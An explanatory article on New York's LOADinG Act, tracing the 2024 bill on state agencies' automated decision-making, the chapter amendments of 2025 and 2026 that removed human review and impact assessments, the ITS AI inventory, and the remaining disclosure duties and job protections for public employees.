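# New York's LOADinG Act: the 2024 signing, the amendments and the state's AI inventory

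## The bill the Legislature passed in June 2024

The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act) is a New York law on how state agencies use software, including artificial intelligence, to make or support decisions about people. The Legislature passed it in June 2024 as Senate bill 7543-B, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 21 December 2024 as chapter 674 of the laws of 2024. As passed, the bill barred agencies from using automated systems for benefits decisions and other consequential work unless trained people oversaw them, and required agencies to test the systems for bias and publish the results. An amendment in February 2025 removed both requirements, as the newsletter Byte Back reported. It substituted public lists of the systems in use and kept protections for state employees.

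The Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which sets technology policy for state agencies, is responsible for one of those lists, a yearly inventory of AI systems. ITS had issued a policy on acceptable use of AI in January 2024, while the bill was still in committee. The bill itself required each agency to assess its own systems and report to the governor and the leaders of the Legislature, and it gave ITS no role.

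### From a June vote to a December signature

The New York constitution gives the governor ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill once the Legislature presents it, according to the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014). If the governor does nothing while the Legislature is in session, the bill becomes law. The rule sets no deadline for presenting a bill, so a bill can wait months after it passes. *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, describes an old informal arrangement in which the governor calls up bills in small batches when ready to act on them. The Legislature passed 839 bills in 2023, too many to review at once, and the most contentious usually go last. Senate rules send a bill to the governor after 45 days unless the sponsor asks the Senate to hold it, which sponsors typically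 do. Open States' log of the bill, *S 7543*, shows that the Senate delivered the LOADinG Act to Hochul on 19 December 2024, more than six months after the vote.

A governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it in exchange for the Legislature's agreement to change it in the following session through a chapter amendment, a separate bill with its own number. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives a hypothetical case. The Legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, and the governor signs on the understanding that a second bill will set the limit at $12,000. The legal limit is $2,000 until the governor signs that second bill.

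The governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs usually negotiate these deals in private. Lobbyists and the agencies that would have to carry out the law may press for changes. As far as Reinvent Albany could tell, the parties have only a handshake agreement, though the group knew of no chapter amendment that had failed. Some amendments fix a wrong cross-reference, while others, in the group's view, gut the bill and spare the governor the publicity of a veto.

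### The sponsors and the vote

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced the bill on 5 June 2023. Assemblymember Steven Otis, also a Democrat, led the New York State Assembly's identical bill, the *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2024), from 14 March 2024. The "B" in the Senate bill's number marks a second round of amendments, a convention that the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains. That final version dates from 3 June 2024, three days before the vote.

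Both houses passed the bill on 6 June 2024, by 61 to 0 in the Senate and 113 to 34 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NY S07543*. All 16 Senate sponsors were Democrats. LegiScan's *NY A09430* lists one Republican, Matthew Slater, among the Assembly sponsors. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds of each house's elected members needed to override a veto, although members who vote for a bill do not always vote to override its veto.

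### Which software and which decisions

The bill covered much more than what most people would call AI. The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2023) defines an automated decision-making system as any software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making". The definition expressly includes systems that apply predefined rules to data. It would therefore have covered an old program that checks an applicant's income against a fixed threshold, as well as a machine-learning model that predicts fraud.

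The definition's examples are systems that generate conclusions or predictions "without meaningful human discretion". An agency that wanted to keep a tool out of the law could have argued that this phrase limits the whole definition, which would exclude software that merely advises a caseworker. The broader reading is probably better, since the examples are given "without limitation" and the main clause covers software that only supports a decision.

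The bill excepted software for basic computerized processes: calculators, spellcheck, autocorrect, spreadsheets and electronic communications. It also excepted tools for internal management, such as ordering office supplies or processing payments. After these exceptions, the bill added the condition that the software must not materially affect anyone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare. On a natural reading, a spreadsheet that an agency used to work out who qualifies for housing aid would not have been exempt.

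The bill's definition of "state agency" covered departments, public authorities, boards, commissions and other state offices. It did not cover the Legislature, the courts, cities, counties or school districts.

Within that range, the strictest rule applied when an agency, or a contractor acting for it, used an automated system in a function that

- related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit;
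- would materially affect the safety, welfare, rights or civil liberties of anyone in the state; or
- affected a right that a statute or the constitution gives an individual.

The agency could use the system for any of these only under "continued and operational meaningful human review". The reviewers had to understand how the system worked and its risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify what it recommended or decided. The bill did not specify how much they had to examine. It referred to review, oversight and control of the decision-making "process", which might mean a person checking every case or a team supervising the system as a whole. For an agency with hundreds of thousands of applications, the difference in cost would be very large.

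The bill also barred agencies from authorizing the purchase of any service or system that relied on automated decision-making for any of the same three functions, unless the system would be under the same review. The rule covered services as well as systems, so an agency could not avoid it by hiring a company to run the software.

The definition of "public assistance benefit" listed cash assistance, grants, child care and housing assistance, unemployment benefits, transportation benefits, education assistance and domestic violence services, but excluded "any federal program that is administered by the federal government or the state". SNAP, the food aid program that the federal government funds and New York administers, falls under that exclusion. The exclusion applied only to this definition, so the two broader tests would probably still have covered software that decided SNAP cases, because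 losing food aid has a material impact on a household's welfare and statutes set out who is entitled to it. Still, an agency's lawyers could dispute whether the duty of review applied to a federal benefit, while it was automatic for a state housing grant.

### The impact assessment

Before using a system that the bill allowed under human review, an agency had to carry out an impact assessment or commission one. At least one of the people responsible for the human review had to sign it. The agency had to repeat the exercise at least every two years, and also before any material change that might alter the system's outcomes. Each assessment was to contain:

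- the system's objectives, and an evaluation of whether it could achieve them;
- a summary of its algorithms, models and AI tools, and of the design and training data behind it;
- tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, with remedies for any differences in performance between groups;
- tests for cybersecurity weaknesses, privacy risks, risks to public health or safety, and foreseeable misuse;
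- the sensitive and personal data that the system needed, how the agency used and stored the data, and what control people had over it;
- the procedure, "if any", for telling people that the agency had used such a system on them, and what their rights and options were.

Because of the words "if any", an agency had to describe its way of notifying people only if it had one, so someone refused a benefit might never have learned that software played a part. The list of characteristics for the discrimination test includes race, religion, sex, familial status, lawful source of income and disability, but omits age.

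The bill's heaviest sanction applied if an assessment found that a system produced discriminatory or biased outcomes. The agency then had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. This requirement overrode any other law. The bill set no threshold for how large a disparity had to be, allowed no time for repairs and did not explain how an agency could bring a corrected system back. This fits poorly with the instruction to outline remedies for differences between groups, since an agency that candidly reported a difference might have had to stop using its system. The agency that stood to lose the system also commissioned the assessment, and its own staff signed it, so it had a reason to find nothing. The bill named no outside body to check the work and set no penalty for ignoring the rules.

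At least 30 days before a system went into use, the agency had to send its assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses, the Assembly speaker and the Senate's temporary president. The bill gave none of the three any power to refuse a system, though they could object during those 30 days. *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI*, a 2024 news report by Quinlan, described this as a strict approval process, which the bill's text does not support.

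The agency also had to post it on its website. The agency could redact information whose release would substantially harm public health or safety, infringe individuals' privacy or significantly impair its ability to protect its technology or operational assets. It could also redact information if the system included technology for detecting or investigating fraud, identity theft, security incidents or other illegal activity, without having to show that publication would do harm. Benefits agencies have obvious uses for fraud detection, so this exception could have covered many of the systems that applicants would most want to know about. In either case, the agency had to publish an explanation of how it had decided to redact.

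### Existing systems and state jobs

The bill also required a one-time disclosure about software already in use. Within a year, every agency with an automated decision-making system had to send the Legislature a description of the system, its vendors, the date its use began, and its purpose, including which human decisions it supported or replaced. The disclosure also had to summarize any impact assessments the agency had already done. This requirement covered every system that met the bill's definition, whatever its function, but agencies did not have to publish the disclosures.

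The disclosure clause took effect immediately. The rules on human review, procurement, jobs and impact assessments were to start in December 2025, a year after the bill became law. The February 2025 amendment removed the human review and impact assessment requirements before any agency had to comply with them.

The bill included broad job protections for state workers. Automated systems could not affect existing rights under collective bargaining agreements or the standing of the unions that represent state workers. Their use could not lead to anyone's discharge or displacement, and the bill counted a cut in regular hours, wages or benefits as partial displacement. Agencies could not transfer state employees' current duties to an automated system.

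They also could not transfer "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". Combined with the definition of an automated decision-making system, this would have been an unusually strong constraint. If the Legislature created a new grant program, for example, the agency might have had to use people rather than software to screen applications, because state employees ordinarily do that work. This could have applied even if no employee would lose a job or an existing task. The clause does not name automated systems as the recipient of the transferred work, which looks like a drafting slip.

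### The case for the bill

Supporters argued that the state already relied on these tools. Gonzalez noted that agencies used automated decision-making to issue driver's licenses, decide who receives public benefits, handle applications for low-income housing and check state taxes (Koprowski, 2024, *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses*). The New York Civil Liberties Union made a similar point about AI in general in September 2024 testimony, arguing that both government agencies and private businesses used automated decision tools widely and deployed them opaquely (NYCLU, 2024).

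The fullest public argument for the bill came from Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions. *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly* appeared in the *Times Union* on 20 October 2024, while the bill awaited Hochul's signature. Gonzalez and Cilento pointed to 25 states that relied on systems from the consulting firm Deloitte to manage Medicaid or other public benefits. Errors in those systems had led to wrongful denials and cancellations, and repairs had cost millions of dollars and taken years. They also cited COMPAS, a program in use since 2009 that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found it racially biased in 2016, and research in 2018 found it no more accurate than a layperson. They argued that when software replaces experts, its failures can go unnoticed for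 years, which is a reason to test it before deployment and to keep trained staff in place.

This is strong evidence that such systems can do serious harm, but it fits the bill less well. Medicaid is a joint federal and state program, and the bill excluded federal programs, so Medicaid may not have counted as a public assistance benefit, and protection might have depended on the bill's broader tests. The bill exempted the judiciary, so it would not have covered a risk score that a judge consulted, though it would have covered one that a state corrections agency used. The article also did not name a failure at a New York agency. Gonzalez and Cilento also reassured readers that, despite its title, the act "does not require legislative oversight of automated decision-making tools".

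After the November 2024 presidential election, the campaign became more partisan in tone. Action Network's online petition *Tell Hochul to sign the LOADinG Act* cited Donald Trump's victory and his closeness to technology billionaires as reasons for New York to act on its own. Its specific demands were already in the bill: an end to buying and using systems that evaluations had found biased, regular public evaluations, and no displacement of state employees.

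## The signing in December 2024 and the amendment of February 2025

Hochul signed the bill on 21 December 2024, two days after the Senate delivered it, and issued an approval memorandum, which Open States lists as number 97. In return, the Legislature was to rewrite most of the law in its next session.

Hochul gave few reasons in public. *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024) quotes a statement that accompanied her approval. She wrote that workers should have a chance to help shape the technology and benefit from it, and that changes were needed so that regulation of automated systems "is done appropriately". Her two examples were clearer disclosures about employment tools and AI systems, and an assurance that AI would not affect employees' rights under existing collective bargaining agreements. These examples do not explain the main changes.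 The bill already protected bargaining rights, and the quoted passage does not mention human review or impact assessments, which the amendment removed.

### Objections to the original duties

The sponsor's memorandum for the amendment gives a fuller reason. It presented the changes as a way to streamline the rules and address concerns that some were unnecessarily burdensome, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, an issue brief critical of the law. The negotiations left little public record, so it is unclear who raised those concerns.

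Five weeks before the signing, two former deputy commissioners of the state tax department had described such a burden in interviews for *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams, 2024). Argi O'Leary, who left the department in 2021, said the bill's definition covered the automated rules the department used to process returns, issue refunds, choose whom to audit and collect debts. O'Leary knew of no AI among these rules. The department said its fraud program, which combined predictive software with other statistical tools and specialist staff, stopped more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013.

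O'Leary's main worry was that the department would be unable to change its software quickly when a new fraud scheme appeared during filing season. Under the bill, O'Leary said, it would have to assess each change and wait 30 days, and meanwhile either delay returns or pay false refunds. The bill did require a new assessment before any material change, but it tied the 30-day notice to the "implementation" of a system, so the department could have argued that updating a system already in use required no wait.

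O'Leary also called it "unworkable" to have a person check each output before the agency acts, though the bill left room for a team to supervise the process as a whole. The other former official, Bill Comiskey, called the bill "overkill" because staff already had the final say on tax assessments and taxpayers could contest them.

Patrick Lyons of the Public Employees Federation (PEF), a union of state workers, defended the duties, arguing that a discriminatory system is easier to fix before an agency starts using it. Adam Thimmesch, a tax professor at the University of Nebraska, praised the bill's aims but pointed out that biased software can still discriminate less than people working alone. Under the bill, an agency had to stop using a system if an assessment found bias, even if the alternative was worse.

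These are good reasons to revise the bill, especially for tax work. They are weaker reasons to drop the duties for every agency.

### How the press and the unions described the law

On 26 December, Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported some of the terms of what it called a last-minute deal. The limits on replacing state workers with AI would expire in July 2028, and agencies could deploy the technology without first testing whether it might undermine civil liberties.

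Other reports described the duties in the unamended bill. ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI*, an Associated Press story, reported that agencies would have to assess their software and publish the results, and that a human would have to monitor any system that decided on unemployment benefits or child care assistance. In the article that quoted Hochul on the need for changes, Justin also wrote that agencies would publish regular impact assessments. City & State's *Hochul’s end-of-year vetoes and signatures* (2024) mentioned "some tweaks" to the provisions on jobs and disclosure. The first two accounts matched the text Hochul had signed, but their readers would have expected safeguards that the Legislature was about to repeal.

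The unions welcomed the law. PEF (2024) hoped it would bring transparency and called it a "rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". The New York State AFL-CIO also praised transparency and protections for state workers. Neither statement mentioned human review or bias testing, although PEF's sample letter urging Hochul to sign had stressed human oversight and the risk of discrimination. The unions may have known by then what the deal would keep, but this is unclear from their statements.

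### What the amendment changed

Otis filed the chapter amendment in the Assembly as A433 on 8 January 2025, and Gonzalez sponsored the identical S822 in the Senate. According to Open States' *S 822* (2025), the Senate passed it on 10 February and the Assembly on 12 February. Hochul signed it on 14 February as chapter 96 of the laws of 2025.

The opening sections of the amendment, as printed in the New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025), repeal four parts of the 2024 law outright:

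- the short title;
- the one-time report to the Legislature on systems already in use;
- the section on impact assessments, which included the duty to stop using biased systems;
- the section on sending assessments to the governor and legislative leaders and publishing them.

The amendment also replaced the human review section with a disclosure rule for employment tools and deleted the definitions of "meaningful human review" and "public assistance benefit". Since the short title is gone, "LOADinG Act" is now only an informal name. A caption on Gonzalez's website (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez speaks before the passing of her government*, 2025) calls the amended bill "previously known as the LOADinG Act".

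| Subject | Bill as passed (chapter 674 of 2024) | After the amendment (chapter 96 of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Any software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, including software that applies fixed rules | Employment decision tools, and AI systems that may directly impact the public |
| Human review | A condition for using software in benefits and other consequential decisions | No requirement |
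| Procurement | No purchase of software for those decisions without human review | No restriction |
| Impact assessments | Before use, before material changes and at least every two years | No requirement |
| Biased systems | Duty to stop using them | No such duty |
| Systems already in use | One report to the Legislature | No report |
| Employment tools | No separate list | Yearly list on each agency's website |
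| AI inventory | None | Yearly public inventory kept by ITS |
| Existing jobs and duties | No displacement of state workers by automated systems, and no transfer of their duties | The same protection, against AI systems only, until 1 July 2028 |
| Future duties | No transfer of work that state workers ordinarily do | No restriction |

### Why the main duties never took effect

The human review section was originally set to take effect on 21 December 2025, according to a January 2025 copy preserved in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 402*.

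The amendment moved the start of the whole 2024 law to 1 July 2025 and made its own repeals effective on the same day. The duties of human review and impact assessment therefore ended on the day they would have begun. (Bloomberg Government's report that the law would take effect in January matches neither version.)

One clause, which required agencies to report to the Legislature on existing systems, was already in force when it was repealed, although the agencies' deadline had not yet arrived. The Manhattan Institute's remark that the law was rewritten before any of it had taken effect is therefore slightly too strong, though it is right about the most important rules.

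### The inventory under section 103-e

The main addition is section 103-e of the State Technology Law, which requires ITS to keep an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* gives the section's text. A system belongs in the inventory if it meets two criteria, one about its technology and one about its effects.

For the first test, an AI system is a machine-based system that uses objectives set by people to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It takes in data, builds a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to suggest information or actions. The section's examples are machine learning, large language models, natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI. The definition excludes basic calculations, "basic automation" and rule-based systems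 in which a predefined trigger sets off a predetermined action.

This exclusion is a large change from the 2024 bill. A program that applies a fixed income limit would now be left out of the inventory, even though it may decide as many cases as a machine-learning model and make as many mistakes. The exclusion would probably also cover many of the tax department's automated rules.

The second test is whether the system, when used, may "directly impact the public". It does so if its use would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights. The section's examples are:

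- assessments of individuals, or decisions about them, in law enforcement, housing, employment, finance, education or health care;
- decisions on access to government benefits or on child welfare;
- the functioning of emergency services or critical infrastructure.

Under the words "meaningfully influence", an agency cannot leave a system out merely because an employee makes the final decision. If a risk score regularly affects which families a child welfare office investigates, the system qualifies. A chatbot that answers general questions, or a writing assistant that a caseworker uses to draft letters, is harder to classify because the section does not define how much influence is meaningful.

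The test is broader than the old rule on benefits in one respect, because section 103-e refers to "government benefits" without excluding federal programs. An AI system that helps decide who receives SNAP would therefore belong in the inventory.

ITS decides what information agencies must supply, which has to include each system's purpose and uses. ITS must post the inventory on the state's open data website on 30 December each year, starting in 2025, and send a copy to the governor and the leaders of both houses. Agencies must submit their information at least 60 days before publication, by 31 October. ITS can also demand any information it needs from an agency, a power that no office had under the 2024 bill.

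The section does not require an entry to include a system's accuracy, the results of any bias tests or the role of human reviewers. ITS could ask for these details in its guidance.

ITS may withhold information if disclosure would jeopardize the security of information technology, or if the information is exempt under article six of the Public Officers Law, the state's Freedom of Information Law. Those exemptions include some trade secrets and law enforcement records. The 2024 bill required a published explanation when assessments were redacted, but section 103-e does not require one for withheld information, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an entry is complete.

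### Lists of employment tools

Each agency must also publish its own list of automated employment decision-making tools. These are programs that "materially" automate or replace human decisions on matters such as hiring, pay, discipline, promotion or dismissal. The first lists were due by 30 December 2025. The agency must describe each tool, give the date its use began and summarize its purpose, and it may add anything else it considers relevant.

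The amendment dropped the word "support" from the old definition. An agency that uses software to rank job applicants could therefore argue that the tool only assists a human recruiter and does not belong on the list. The same tool might still belong in the ITS inventory, which covers systems that meaningfully influence hiring. The definition of an employment tool still covers any software that uses algorithms, so a simple filter that rejects every applicant without a particular license might count as an employment tool but not as an AI system.

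The lists are also less detailed than the report that the amendment repealed, since they need not include vendors' names or the human decisions that a tool replaces. However, that report would have been submitted only once, and only to the Legislature.

### Job protections until 2028

The protections for state workers moved from the technology law to section 80 of the Civil Service Law, which deals with layoffs. They still prevent agencies from using AI to displace employees, to weaken union agreements or to take over duties that employees currently perform, even if nobody loses a job. They expire on 1 July 2028. New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) extended them to local government employees without changing that date.

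Most of the wording is unchanged, but the protections became narrower in two ways. The law no longer bans transferring future duties, so an agency that takes on a new kind of work can give it to software from the start. The remaining rules apply only to AI systems as section 103-e defines them, so clerks might have no claim under this law if an agency replaced them with a program that followed fixed rules, or with an AI system that did purely internal work.

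The Manhattan Institute goes too far in arguing that the law keeps AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now perform. Its argument that the law may make agencies too cautious is better. The law does not define "displacement" or "duties", and an agency that reads those terms too narrowly risks a dispute with a union, so agencies may avoid useful systems that the law permits. This is a prediction, and the Manhattan Institute found no public dispute under the law when it searched court and labor board decisions.

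### An unemployment claim under both versions

Suppose the state labor department wants to buy a machine-learning program that scores unemployment claims for signs of fraud and recommends which to deny.

Under the bill as passed, the department could have authorized the purchase only if trained staff with the power to overrule the program would oversee it. Before using the program, the department would have had to assess it through tests for accuracy and bias, with one of the responsible reviewers signing the assessment. The governor and legislative leaders would have received the assessment at least 30 days before the program went into use. The department would also have had to post it online, but could have redacted details because the program detects fraud. If the reviewers found that the program wrongly flagged immigrants more often than other claimants, and considered this discrimination,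 the department would have had to stop using both the program and its scores.

Under the amended law, the department can buy and use the program without meeting any of those conditions. The program is an AI system that influences access to benefits, so the department has to report it to ITS. If the department starts using it in January 2026, the public may first learn of it from the inventory of 30 December 2026, after almost a year of recommended denials. The program does not belong on the department's own list, because its recommendations are about benefits, not employment. The department would probably not have to disclose software that denied claims by fixed rules.

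The job protections might still keep people involved. If examiners already screen claims for fraud, the department cannot hand that work to the program before July 2028. But the rule does not require anyone to check a particular score, and it does not apply if the program does a kind of screening that no employee did before.

A claimant could still appeal a denial under either version, and the ITS AI policy separately called for human oversight. But neither version guaranteed that the claimant would learn that software had been used in the decision.

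### Lost safeguards or a first step

The amendment can be seen as removing the law's safeguards or as a workable first step toward transparency. The Manhattan Institute takes the first view, although its main complaint is about the job protections. It notes that the bill had no employment provisions until its final version of 3 June 2024. The amendment largely kept those late additions but not the rules on human review and impact assessments, which had been the bill's purpose. The Civil Service Employees Association, another public employees' union, likewise summarized chapter 96 as transparency about AI and protection from displacement (Terry, 2025, *CSEA Support for S.7599-C (Gonzalez) / A. 8295-D (Otis)*).

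There is a reasonable case for the more favorable view. The 2024 bill relied on agencies to test their own systems and gave them a reason to find no bias, so its safeguards might have been weaker than they appeared. It also didn't provide a single public list of the systems the state was using. A yearly inventory gives legislators, journalists and advocates a place to start examining those systems, and a central office can ask agencies why one is missing from the list.

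However, disclosure can replace testing only if someone acts on what the inventory reveals, and the amended law requires nobody to do so. A claimant can learn from an entry that the state uses a fraud model, but the entry need not show whether the model works. Narrower changes could have met the strongest objections. Michelle Merola, a lawyer whom Williams interviewed, suggested exempting some tax operations where taxpayers could appeal. The Legislature could also have kept the duties but limited them to AI systems as defined in section 103-e, exempting much of the older rule-based software. Instead, the amendment removed the duties even for benefits decisions, where the case for them was strongest.

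For people subject to automated decisions, then, it is more accurate to describe the law as stripped of its safeguards. The inventory could also be a first step, depending on what the Legislature did next. In June 2025, before the amended law had taken effect, both houses passed another bill by Gonzalez and Otis that would restore impact assessments and extend them to local government.

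## The wider act of 2025 and its amendment in February 2026

Gonzalez introduced the second bill, S7599, on 23 April 2025, about ten weeks after Hochul signed the amendment to the first law. The bill went through three rounds of changes in the Senate. The final version, S7599-C, passed the Senate 59 to 0 on 12 June and the Assembly 143 to 2 on 16 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Far fewer Assembly members opposed it than had opposed the 2024 bill, although it covered many more public bodies.

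The Senate delivered the bill to Hochul on 8 December 2025, and she signed it on 19 December as chapter 711 of that year's laws. Hochul had spent the preceding weeks negotiating chapter amendments to pending bills, according to WRVO's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025). Otis filed the amendment to this act on 7 January 2026.

### What the act restored

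The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) repeated much of the 2024 bill. It brought back impact assessments, the 30 days' notice to the governor and legislative leaders, and the duty to stop using software that an assessment found to be biased. These rules formed a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law.

The 2024 bill had applied only to state agencies. Article 5 applied to every "government agency", which included counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public authorities, and police and fire districts. It also included SUNY, the State University of New York, and its New York City counterpart, CUNY (the City University of New York).

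The act also covered more uses of software. The 2024 bill required assessments only for benefits and other consequential decisions, while the 2025 act apparently required one for every "automated decision-making tool" except office software and tools for internal management. The 2025 definition of a tool left out the 2024 phrase "without meaningful human discretion", so agencies could no longer cite it to exclude software that only gave advice. It also excluded employment tools, which agencies already had to list under the February 2025 amendment.

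This would have been a heavy burden for small governments. Even a village that licensed a single tool from a vendor would have had to complete a full assessment at least every two years. The act made no allowance for a government's size and provided no money for the work.

The act still lacked one of the main safeguards of 2024. It defined "meaningful human review" and required a person responsible for that review to sign each assessment, but it did not require agencies to have human reviewers or restore the restriction on buying software that would operate without them.

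The drafting made this gap worse. The assessment clause applied to tools "permitted under section five hundred two" with human review, but section 502 only required agencies to publish lists and did not permit or forbid any tool. The drafters seem to have carried the wording over from the 2024 bill, where it referred to the rule on human review. An agency whose software decided cases with no human involvement could have argued that the clause did not apply to it. Courts might have rejected that argument, but if they had accepted it, the use that most needed testing would have been exempt.

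### Two kinds of list

The act would have given the public two new sources of information. Section 502 required each government agency to publish a yearly list of its automated decision-making tools, with the same details as the existing lists of employment tools. A new section 103-f required ITS to keep an inventory of the tools that state agencies used, separate from the AI inventory under section 103-e.

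The second inventory would have filled a large gap in the first, because section 103-f did not exclude software that follows fixed rules. It also was not limited to tools that might directly impact the public, although the general exception for internal software still applied.

The act also revived the one-time report to the Legislature on existing tools and required it from every government agency.

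The act's timetable did not work. Article 5 was to take effect on 19 December 2026, a year after the signing, but the rest of the act took effect immediately. Read literally, section 103-f required ITS to publish the new inventory on 30 December 2025, eleven days after Hochul signed the act. Agencies had to submit their information 60 days before publication, a date that had already passed when she signed. The inventory also depended on the definition of a tool in Article 5, which would not apply for another year.

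### The unions' case and Hochul's objections

In a letter of 14 July 2025 on behalf of PEF's 54,000 members, Lyons (2025) urged Hochul to sign the bill. Lyons argued that the state needed to monitor how agencies acquired and used AI and to review the systems periodically because existing applications had made significant errors, but Lyons gave no examples. Lyons argued more convincingly that people cannot easily challenge discrimination by software if they do not know which programs agencies use or how agencies use them. Lyons also welcomed the ban on displacing workers or cutting their normal hours.

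New York State United Teachers (2025), a union of school and college employees, argued in its memorandum of support that governments often used AI without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected. It mentioned decisions on benefits, and possible uses in tutoring and educational counseling. The union also wrongly stated that the February 2025 amendment required continued human review of automated systems, and that the new bill would extend this protection to schools, colleges and local governments. The amendment had removed that requirement, and the new bill did not restore it.

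Hochul's reasons for seeking changes are unclear. LegiScan lists her approval memorandum only by its number, 86. The amendment suggests that cost and workload mattered, since it lets local bodies disclose only what is feasible. It also removed largely the same duties that Hochul had negotiated out of the first law a year earlier.

Concern for local governments would be a good reason to limit the assessments, but it does not explain the repeal of the second ITS inventory, which imposed no duties on local governments. State agencies already had to report their AI systems to ITS and could have added their rule-based software. Duplication is a reasonable objection to the second inventory, because a machine-learning model that flagged fraud would have belonged in both, but the Legislature could have avoided this by widening section 103-e instead.

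### What the amendment repealed

Hochul signed the amendment, S8831 in the Senate and A9487 in the Assembly, on 13 February 2026 as chapter 86 of the laws of 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). The amendment's first three sections, as printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), repeal Article 5, section 103-f and the one-time report to the Legislature. The repeals took effect at the same time as the 2025 act, so no agency had to carry out an assessment under that act.

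Some accounts of the signing described duties that stayed in the statute for only eight weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) reported that the act aimed to make bodies from law enforcement to local school districts disclose details of their AI use. A legal note, JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*, did mention that heavy chapter amendments had narrowed the 2024 law.

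The amendment replaced the broad lists with a much smaller duty for local bodies. A new section 402-a requires "covered entities" to publish a yearly list of their automated employment decision-making tools. The term includes counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, SUNY, CUNY, community colleges and boards of cooperative educational services, which provide shared programs for groups of school districts. The first lists are due by 30 December 2026.

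Local bodies have to publish a list only "to the extent feasible", and the same condition applies to the details of each tool. The section does not define "feasible", specify who decides what is feasible, or set a penalty for publishing nothing. A resident who finds no list on a town's website cannot tell whether the town has no such tools, considers disclosure impractical, or has ignored the law.

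The larger loss concerns software unrelated to employment. Suppose a county buys a program that scores reports of child abuse and recommends which to investigate first. Under the 2025 act as passed, the county would have had to list the program publicly and, on the broader reading, assess it for bias and publish the results. Under the amended law, the county does not have to disclose the program, because section 402-a covers only employment tools and the ITS inventory covers only state agencies. The county would, however, have to list any software it used to reject job applicants, if feasible.

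### Stronger protections for local employees

The amendment kept the job protections and improved them in one important respect. The 2025 act had added protections for school and university staff, but its ban on transferring employees' duties to software referred to employees "of the state or any agency or public authority thereof", so a school district could have argued that the ban did not cover its staff. The equivalent ban in the Civil Service Law did not mention local government employees either, although supporters had presented the bill as protecting them.

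The amendment corrected these errors by naming the employees of school districts, universities, counties, cities, towns and villages. Najee Walker wrote in PEF's publication that the 2025 act extended protections against layoffs, displacement and pay cuts to SUNY, school districts and municipalities. That description fits the amended law better than the bill the Legislature passed.

In exchange, the amendment limited the protections to AI systems again, after the 2025 act had extended them to most automated decision-making tools.

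The amendment also made the 2025 act expire on 1 July 2028. It states this date only for that act, but its own new sections take effect "in the same manner", and the Senate's online code gives the same expiry date for section 402-a. Unless the Legislature extends the law, local bodies will therefore have to publish lists only twice, in December 2026 and December 2027.

### An error in the online code

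The amendment has already repealed the rules in Article 5 and section 103-f, but the New York State Senate's website gives a later date. *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies*, in a revision dated 27 February 2026, shows Article 5 with the note "Repealed July 1, 2028", and *Automated decision-making tool inventory* shows section 103-f with the same note. A reader could easily conclude from these entries that the rules apply until then and that the assessments are still required.

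The revision is two weeks newer than the amendment and includes at least one of its changes. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* gives the text of section 402-a, which did not exist before the amendment. Most likely, the editors applied the new expiry date to everything the 2025 act had added but overlooked the immediate repeals. They seem to have made another mistake earlier, when the New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025) gave the start date for the assessments as 12 December 2026, a week less than a year after the signing.

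The final law probably includes the repeals. BillTrack50 lists the signed bill as S8831, without the letter that would mark an amended version, so Hochul almost certainly signed the text that Gonzalez introduced. The bill's title in the same record also refers to the repeal of provisions in the State Technology Law. The official text of chapter 86 would settle the question.

The amendment repealed only part of the 2025 act. It kept the job protections for school staff, which still needed an end date, so the act's expiry date does not show that the online version is correct. The State Technology Law has two sections numbered 103-f, which may add to the confusion. The amendment repeals only one of them, which it identifies by the bill that created it.

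Article 5 and the second inventory are therefore best treated as repealed, whatever the February 2026 revision shows. It is unclear whether the Senate has since corrected its website. Because of the error, a town might pay for an assessment that no law requires, or a person refused a benefit might demand one that the agency never had to produce.

### The remaining disclosure duties

After the amendments of 2025 and 2026, these duties remain:

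- State agencies must report AI systems that may directly impact the public to ITS by 31 October each year.
- ITS must publish the AI inventory on 30 December each year and send a copy to the governor and legislative leaders.
- State agencies must publish their own lists of employment tools by 30 December each year. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* gives no expiry date for this duty.
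- Local governments, school districts, boards of cooperative educational services and public universities and colleges must publish similar lists "to the extent feasible", starting by 30 December 2026. This duty expires on 1 July 2028.

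## The AI inventory and what it leaves out, 2025 to 2026

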